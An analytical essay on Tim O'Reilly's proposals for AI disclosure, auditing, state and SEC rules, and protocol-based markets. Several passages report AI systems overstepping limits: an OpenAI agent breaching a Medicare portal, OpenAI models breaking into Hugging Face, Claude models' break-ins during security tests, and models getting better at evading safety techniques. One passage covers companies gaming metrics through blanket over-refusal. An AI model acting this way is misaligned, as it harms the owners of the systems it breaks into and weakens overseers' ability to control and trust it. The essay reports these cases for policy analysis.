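The standard is also the hardest part to produce. O'Reilly and Strauss had founded a project to work on this, and in the foreword to the 2025 repost the project admits that "we didn't get very far initially" because it lacked a standard language.

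### The pause letter and the one-way door

O'Reilly was responding to a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He objects that harms to society as a whole are usually hard to foresee. He asks whether an "assembly line pause" in 1908, the year of the first Model T, would have helped anyone anticipate what industrial production would do to the world. Given so much uncertainty, he would rather build institutions that can hold companies to account than try to prevent "every imagined particular harm".

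Forecasts of specific harms do deserve that skepticism, but the letter also asked the labs to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. It called for new regulators and a system of auditing and certification as well. O'Reilly mentions none of this. The two sides wanted many of the same institutions but disagreed about whether to train bigger models while building them. O'Reilly's strongest argument is that people learn to manage these systems by running them, but that learning could have continued during the pause because the letter didn't ask anyone to switch off existing models.

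He accepts that governments may need to act ahead of industry practice in one case, when a decision is very hard to reverse, which Bezos calls a "one way door". His example is small language models that run on a laptop, since nobody can recall them once they spread. The weights of Meta's LLaMA models had leaked the month before. He doesn't say how to decide which other risks qualify. Losing control of a powerful AI system would be about as hard to undo as anything, and if that qualifies, he has conceded much of the letter's case.

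### The registry and the executive order

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed a more limited first step. Developers of large models would tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the models themselves. Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, studies law and regulation and had advised OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

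The proposal's one strong enforcement measure was a ban on deploying or using an unregistered model. The ban would apply to customers as well as developers, so a bank buying an AI service would ask for proof of registration. The registry imposed no requirements on how a model behaved. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted the registry with the EU's draft AI Act, which would have put model details in a public database. *AI Model Registries*, a 2024 report written in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, developed the idea further.

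On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. In *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, O'Reilly (2023) at first called it "a great piece of work", based on the announcement alone. He was pleased that it compelled developers to disclose red-teaming results, but wanted them to disclose more, including training data sources, operating metrics, energy use, and how they handled user complaints.

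Then O'Reilly read the full text and added a much angrier update. The reporting requirement applied only to future models trained with far more computing power than existing ones. He concluded that AI companies had persuaded the administration to regulate only "science-fiction existential risks" and had "hit a home run" against effective regulation.

He was right that the order did not cover ChatGPT, but he exaggerated how far it fell below the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. He put the gap at "orders of magnitude", while outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of the threshold. His proposed registry would also have missed most of the models then in use, because its threshold was to be "near and slightly above" GPT-4's capabilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

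### Who writes the rules, and who pays the auditor

O'Reilly wants AI companies to draft the first set of metrics themselves. One objection is that they will pick metrics that make them look good. He answers that accounting also began with merchants, who kept books for their own use, and that regulators without inside knowledge will "hallucinate" plausible but impractical rules. This answer does not address the companies' self-interest.

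The history of GAAP is less reassuring than O'Reilly makes it sound. In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board proposed that companies deduct the value of employee stock options from their profits. Companies lobbied hard against it, the Senate passed a resolution opposing it by 88 votes to 9, and the board settled for disclosure in a footnote. It didn't require the deduction until December 2004. So for a decade an independent body failed to make companies deduct the kind of pay that he blames for corporate misbehavior.

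Auditors have a conflict of interest too, because the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. O'Reilly barely addresses this, mentioning only that some auditors might work for the government.

There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can make them more truthful. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, auditors there routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement fairly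 easily.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, but that most people don't read loan terms, privacy policies or medical consent forms, and wouldn't understand them if they did. They mainly criticize disclosures meant for ordinary people facing complicated decisions. The reports O'Reilly proposes would go largely to auditors, regulators and investors, who read such documents for a living, so the objection is much weaker against his proposal.

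O'Reilly expects the market to give expert readers a reason to act. Once securities law required standard accounts, banks began to demand them before making loans, and investors used them to decide what to buy. He suspects that this kind of scrutiny would achieve more than a central AI auditing agency.

O'Reilly's reliance on investors is strange, because in 2017 he said that their pursuit of share price drove companies to harm people. Investors who learn that a chatbot's rate of harmful answers has doubled will mind if this threatens profits, for example through lawsuits or lost customers, but they may well be pleased if the harm is profitable. Business customers and insurers seem more likely to punish a company for a bad number, and O'Reilly would have done better to build his case on them.

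In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (2024), Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that a system's code and weights reveal little about how it will behave. An algorithm that isn't given a person's race can still discriminate by using information correlated with it, and some problems appear only when many people use a system or it interacts with other systems. Yoo therefore wants information about training data, testing before release and evaluation afterwards, which supports O'Reilly's emphasis on operating data. Yoo also sees a legal obstacle to mandatory disclosure, because the US government may owe compensation to a company if it passes on the company's trade secrets. O'Reilly accepts that some metrics would have to be shared only with auditors.

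Companies can also game whatever they have to report. In the chatbot example, suppose the company widens its definition of forbidden requests to include another 50,000 requests that the model always refuses. The reported rate falls from 2% to 1%, even though the model still gives the same 1,000 harmful answers. The company could also train the model to refuse anything remotely suspicious, which would lower the rate but make the product worse for people with innocent questions.

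O'Reilly's partial defense against misreporting is to require disclosure of the figures that managers themselves rely on, because a company that falsifies those misleads itself. But once a regulator sees a figure, the company has a reason to keep a more accurate one for private use. Auditors might catch this if they could inspect internal dashboards.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers must document their models, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as loss of human control. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but left these duties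 in place.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

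New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). The replacement text copies much of California's law but adds registration and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (New York State Senate bill, 2026).

| O'Reilly's proposal | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular operating metrics | No | No | No, but the regulator may add reporting rules |
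| Common standards for measurement | Voluntary code of practice, no fixed metrics | Developers describe how they use existing standards | As in California |
| Regulator | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general |
| Routine independent audits | No, though the AI Office can evaluate models | No, developers report their use of outside evaluators | As in California |
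| Incident reports | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Public incident ledger | No | No, reports are exempt from public records law | No, but anonymized annual summaries from 2028 |
| Training data | Public summary | Required by a separate state law | No |
| Registration | Developers notify the Commission of the largest models | No | Developers register and the state publishes a list |

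Both state legislatures declare that "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosure is necessary, a position close to O'Reilly's. But neither law standardizes any measurement, so the two hypothetical chatbot companies could still publish 0.1% and 2% for the same record. Both laws focus on catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so O'Reilly's complaint about the executive order applies to them too.

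New York comes closest to his model. It has put a financial regulator in charge, and large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They also share the cost of the office that oversees them, and a similar common fund could pay for auditors. The penalty for failing to register is weak, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A full year of daily fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Violations of the main duties carry penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offenses. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November, when the attorney general announced a new AI enforcement unit.

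Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. People in Europe are more worried about the lack of auditors. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter that says the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

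### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November.

Prompt reporting would have let the government find out what the agent had reached, close the hole and warn anyone affected. A public entry about the June breach in an incident ledger might also have alerted other companies before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. A reporting deadline would have helped only if OpenAI knew about the breach.

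The new American laws probably wouldn't have required a report. California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions, so New York's 72-hour reporting deadline probably wouldn't have applied. Even a qualifying incident would be reported to state officials, who could pass the report on but wouldn't have to tell a foreign government.

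Frase's ledger, modeled on systems for reporting consumer fraud and cyberattacks, could record smaller cases, which are often the useful ones because they reveal a fault before it does serious damage. According to Uuk, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected.

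## The AI Disclosures Project and its turn to market design

O'Reilly's 2023 proposal needed somebody to work out what AI companies should report and how to measure it. He and Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project in early 2024 to do this. In July, the Social Science Research Council, a research nonprofit in New York, announced the project as its newest program. O'Reilly and Strauss hoped to arrive at "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", a counterpart to GAAP.

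The project set out to study AI as companies deploy and sell it. Most governance work at the time dealt with what models could do and how bad actors might misuse them. The Social Science Research Council said this work overlooked the risks from competition for market share and profit, such as when a company spends too little on preventing a danger it knows about. O'Reilly later compared testing models only before release to inspecting cars at the factory and ignoring how people use them on the road.

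The Omidyar Network, which had also sponsored the earlier research on rents, funded the work along with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The AI Disclosures Project lists Sloan's support as ending in 2025 and gives no end date for the other two. Strauss dates his own post at the council from 2024 to 2026. The project's host is now Code for Science & Society, a charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor so that donors can deduct their gifts from tax, according to the AI Disclosures Project's *Be a part of our mission*. The host's entry for the project, Code for Science & Society's *AI Disclosures Project*, gives its purpose as "participatory, decentralized AI markets" and mentions disclosure only in the project's name.

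### Three studies from 2025

The Social Science Research Council published the project's main research as working papers. In "Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data", Sruly Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss asked whether OpenAI had trained its models on O'Reilly Media books that only paying customers could read. They turned 13,962 paragraphs from 34 books into a multiple-choice quiz. Each question offered the exact passage and three paraphrases. A model that often picks the original may have been trained on it, but it may also just be good at recognizing human prose. So the researchers compared the model's scores on books published before its training data ended with its scores on books published afterwards, which could not have been in that data.

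GPT-4o scored 82% on the paywalled text, meaning that in a random pairing of older and newer material, it would do better on the older material 82% of the time, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same training cutoff, scored about 50%. This is some evidence that the newer books weren't simply harder, although a smaller model might also be less sensitive to differences in style. The study is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was trained on some of the text, but weak evidence of how OpenAI obtained it, since users could have pasted passages into ChatGPT and OpenAI could have trained on those conversations.

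O'Reilly Media has an interest in the answer because it publishes the books and would gain if AI companies had to pay for them. Its involvement also made the test possible, because the researchers had to know which pages were behind the paywall. Later accounts stated the finding more strongly. *Year One*, the AI Disclosures Project's August 2025 review, described the research as "showing" that OpenAI increasingly trains on paywalled material. By October 2026, Tim O'Reilly was writing that the AI companies "have more or less pirated our books", but a test of one company's models gives limited support for a claim that broad.

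For "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research," Strauss, Isobel Moure and their colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading AI companies and six leading American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. About one in eight, or 1,178, dealt with safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Few papers covered medicine, finance, persuasion or copyright.

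This supports the project's case for studying AI as deployed, but the sample exaggerates the gap. It left out researchers at hospitals and banks, who might well study medical and financial AI. Companies may also analyze their detailed data on how people use their products without publishing the results, which O'Reilly would say is his complaint.

The third study, "The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results", measured how often AI search systems credit the websites they read. Strauss, Jangho Yang and their colleagues used about 14,000 conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. For an average question, Gemini and Sonar each left about three relevant sites uncredited. Gemini answered 34% of questions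 without fetching any page, and GPT-4o did so for 24%. The researchers count this as a form of exploitation, which seems unfair because plenty of questions don't need a search.

LMArena users aren't typical, and these systems have changed since the study. The GPT-4o result probably matters more than the percentages. The model appeared to leave almost nothing uncredited, but the researchers think this was because OpenAI's logs showed only some of the pages it had read. The company that revealed the least looked best, which is a strong argument for a common reporting rule. The project proposed one in October 2025.

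### Putting AI into company filings

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to extend to AI the kind of disclosure rules it adopted for cybersecurity in 2023. Those rules require US public companies to report a serious breach on Form 8-K, which is due within four business days of certain major events, and to describe in their annual 10-K how they manage cybersecurity risks.

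The SEC would first publish guidance on which AI incidents are material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know about them. The proposal's examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, and sudden loss of access to another company's model. A change to a model would require a filing only if it meaningfully affected the business. The new section of the 10-K would cover who oversees AI, how the company tests it, and which suppliers it depends on. The SEC would also prosecute "AI washing", or false claims about a company's use of AI.

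The operating metrics from 2023 remain, but with a much smaller role. If a model's rate of harmful answers departed sharply from its usual level, the company's lawyers would have to consider whether to file an 8-K. Nobody outside the company would see the rate unless the lawyers decided the change was material.

To show that current filings fall short, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small OpenAI model to classify the tone of the 7,440 with enough text, and it rated 67% positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral. They conclude that companies mostly use the form to announce good news. That is probably true, but companies are required to report important signed contracts, which are good news. The classification can't show how many failures went unreported, and the paper gives no comparable figures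 for filings on other subjects.

A harder problem was that OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so none of this would have applied to them. Before 2012, a large company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who aren't "accredited" (wealthy or high-earning) investors, and stopped counting employees paid in stock. Investors can pool their money in a special purpose vehicle, which counts as one shareholder, so 4,000 people investing through 40 vehicles count as 40 shareholders. The plan would count the people behind each vehicle and limit how much a company could raise privately.

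The authors suggest faster incident reports as a fair trade if the SEC lets companies stop reporting every quarter, a change the Long Term Stock Exchange had proposed. A footnote discloses that O'Reilly is an investor in that exchange.

### What investors wouldn't ask about

The companion article *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) contrasts two stories about AI risk. In one, a superintelligence escapes human control. In the other, AI is a commercial technology, and its dangers come from the pressure to make a profit and capture markets. Strauss and O'Reilly write that "only one belongs in corporate filings", meaning the second. The article ends, "AI doesn't need a priesthood. It needs a prospectus." This is a harder line than O'Reilly took in 2023, when he treated alignment as a problem for both the present and the future.

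Like the 2023 proposal, the SEC plan depends on investors, who care about harm to the company, which can be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people bad tax advice and each pays a $100 penalty, for a total of $100 million. If the company reimburses the one user in a hundred who complains, it loses $1 million, or 0.01% of profit for a company that earns $10 billion a year.

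Strauss and colleagues point out that a small sum can still be material for other reasons, and a lawsuit or scandal might make this one material. But lawsuits and scandals tend to come after somebody has discovered the harm, and disclosure was supposed to reveal it. The plan works better for failures that hurt both the company and its customers, such as an outage at a bank. Strauss and colleagues concede that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk.

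The SEC has mostly moved away from requiring more disclosure. On December 4, 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report its material effects. The vote was 14 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) describes how Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rebuffed the idea the same day, saying existing rules already require companies to report whatever is material. In March 2026 he warned against "disclosure checklists", according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). In May the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Companies would then get the less frequent reporting offered in the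 exchange without having to file the extra incident reports.

Enforcement is the only part of the plan with some momentum. In *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, Prentice (2026) reported for Reuters on October 30 that the SEC was examining what AI companies tell investors. No companies were named in the interview, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). In a 2024 case, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 over false or misleading claims about their use of AI.

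### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic came under the SEC's rules when it decided to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, almost a year after the companion article. The filing includes the story that supposedly didn't belong in corporate filings. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that systems might take harmful actions on their own. One of the possible causes it lists, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is "errors in objective specification", which is the same problem as O'Reilly's runaway objective function.

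Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic says that its models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the filing also discloses the break-ins by four Claude models during security tests. Mills puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

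Mills calls these some of the most extreme warnings ever to appear in such a filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down, mentioning extinction only briefly and in the passive voice. Both can be right, because the warnings are startling for a prospectus but mild compared with the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

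Existing law, without a special AI item, got a leading AI lab to tell investors about loss of control. This supports Atkins's position, as well as O'Reilly's view that going public forces companies to disclose information. But companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors find it harder to sue over risks they knew about. The rules on risk factors also don't require companies to report how often their models give harmful answers, or any other figure that investors could compare with a competitor's.

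The founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake will choose a majority of the directors. Investors who dislike what they read can sell their shares, but they can't take over the board. O'Reilly has argued both for and against shielding companies from investors in this way. In 2017 he admired companies that could defy the stock market, while the 2025 article calls Anthropic's public-benefit structure an "accountability shield" in practice.

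### How a protocol discloses and governs

In March 2025, seven months before the SEC plan, the AI Disclosures Project had already begun to use the word "disclosure" differently. In *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025), the project wrote that disclosure "should not be seen as a mandate from regulators" and compared it to the protocols that run the internet. A protocol is an agreed set of rules for how systems exchange information and act on it. The essay quotes an earlier paper that said the time for rules on operating metrics "is now", but a little later says it is "too early to standardize" them.

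For example, when a browser requests a web page, it sends the server a short message with the page's address, its own name and the languages it accepts. The server replies with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page, and then usually the page itself. O'Reilly calls these "functional" disclosures because the exchange depends on them. They also let the server set terms, such as requiring a password or sending a command-line program something different from what it sends to Chrome.

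He thinks the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does the same for AI. Anthropic introduced it as an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A server sends the AI application a list of its tools and the inputs each one requires. The model selects a tool, the application sends the request, and the server returns a result. The server's operator can limit which tools each customer may use and log every request.

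MCP also saves developers work. They would otherwise need 100 separate connections to link five AI applications to 20 services. Under a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 25. A small company can then join without negotiating with every AI lab. O'Reilly believes this turned a winner-takes-all race into something more like the web, where many companies can succeed.

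He described the change of direction in April 2026, in O'Reilly Radar's *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*. The project had wanted governments to require companies to report these metrics while politicians were still keen to regulate AI. "Unfortunately, that window was very short," he writes. He says the failure "turned out to be productive" because it made the project look for other points of leverage. He still believes that regulators should focus on AI as deployed and that companies should disclose their business models and operating metrics, but he no longer expects a regulator to make them do so soon.

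His account runs from disclosures to protocols to markets. It leaves out the SEC plan, which the project had published only six months earlier, and so makes the path sound straighter than it was. The window had closed on the kind of regulation he wanted, but not on regulation in general, since California's law had applied since January.

### What a voluntary protocol can and can't do

A protocol can spread across borders without a vote in any legislature, and companies adopt it because they lose business if they can't connect. It can also change quickly. O'Reilly's favorite example is the internet protocols' victory over OSI, a carefully planned set of network standards that European telephone monopolies and most governments backed. The internet protocols were simpler, and researchers had improved them through use. A protocol can also supply information when someone needs it, while an annual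 report may arrive months too late.

But it works only on those who choose to follow it, and only for information the exchange requires. A program can give a false name when it requests a web page. AI crawlers can ignore website owners' posted instructions to stay away. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face instead of requesting permission through a protocol.

A law can compel a company to reveal what it would prefer to hide and punish it for lying. O'Reilly gives a good example, though he uses it to make a different point. OpenAI says that commercial considerations play no part when ChatGPT shows a user a Booking.com widget rather than one from Airbnb, a claim O'Reilly finds "hard to take at face value". MCP can transmit the booking, but it can't show how OpenAI chose the widget. Somebody with the power to inspect OpenAI's records would have to check the claim, much as O'Reilly proposed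 in 2023.

His other comparisons also depend on law more than he suggests. He describes accounting standards and the rules of the road as protocols that evolved, but Congress required public companies to report their finances, and police enforce traffic laws.

### Paying people for what they know

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to rules under which self-interested people will produce it. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, someone who values a painting at $100 does best to bid exactly $100. Bidding less wouldn't reduce the price, and might lose them the painting. Bidding more would make a difference only if someone else had bid more than $100, and then they would overpay. The rule gives bidders a reason to reveal what the painting is worth to them.

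O'Reilly wants similar rules for AI and the people whose work it uses, modeled on YouTube's Content ID. Music companies used to demand that YouTube take down videos containing their songs. With Content ID, a music company supplies a copy of each song, and software looks for matches in the videos people upload. The company can then block a video or earn advertising money from it. Many choose the money, so the videos stay up and YouTube earns money too.

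Content ID is a less voluntary example than it looks, because YouTube had good legal reason to offer the music companies a deal. Copyright law let them demand that YouTube remove their music, and the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, the year YouTube introduced the system. Content ID also belongs to a single company, while O'Reilly wants mechanisms "that no single gatekeeper can control". Software can find a song in a video much more easily than it can find a book's contribution to a chatbot's answer.

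By October 2026 O'Reilly was arguing for markets in human expertise. *Human-Pilled* starts from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded that methods relying on computation eventually beat those built on human knowledge. O'Reilly agrees with Sutton but thinks a model that has absorbed everything is too general and that people supply the focus.

His evidence is a story from his own company. An engineering manager asked to hire another person, and an AI agent that examined the department's work recommended the hire. Andrew Odewahn, O'Reilly Media's chief technology officer, then had the model use O'Reilly Expert Intelligence, the company's MCP service. The model's new answer, which drew on a Google book about running large computer systems, was that another hire would make things worse and that the team should first find out why it had so much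 repetitive manual work.

The second answer sounds better, but O'Reilly doesn't report whether it was right. He says that much of the knowledge was already in the model. In the same essay he explains that some words carry so much context that naming a productivity method is enough to get ChatGPT to apply it. Odewahn might therefore have got the same advice for free by naming the Google book. A paid service would have to offer something more, such as newer material or a reliable way to pay authors. If Sutton is right, the market may also shrink as models improve.

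The AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly co-directs and which raises tax-deductible donations, is now designing a market in which his company plans to sell. The project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* lists four prototypes. One is a marketplace that would pay authors for "skills", packages of instructions that teach an AI agent how to do a job. The others deal with portable AI memory, communication between agents, and a registry of information that improves agents' work. In his April essay, O'Reilly wrote that his company was working out how to turn its own and its authors' knowledge into skills and sell them.

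O'Reilly is open about this, and a publisher probably understands the problem better than most. But buyers will need a way to find the best skills, and O'Reilly Media would benefit from ranking high in the results. O'Reilly and Strauss spent years showing what Amazon did with its power over rankings, so somebody with nothing to sell should control how skills are ranked.
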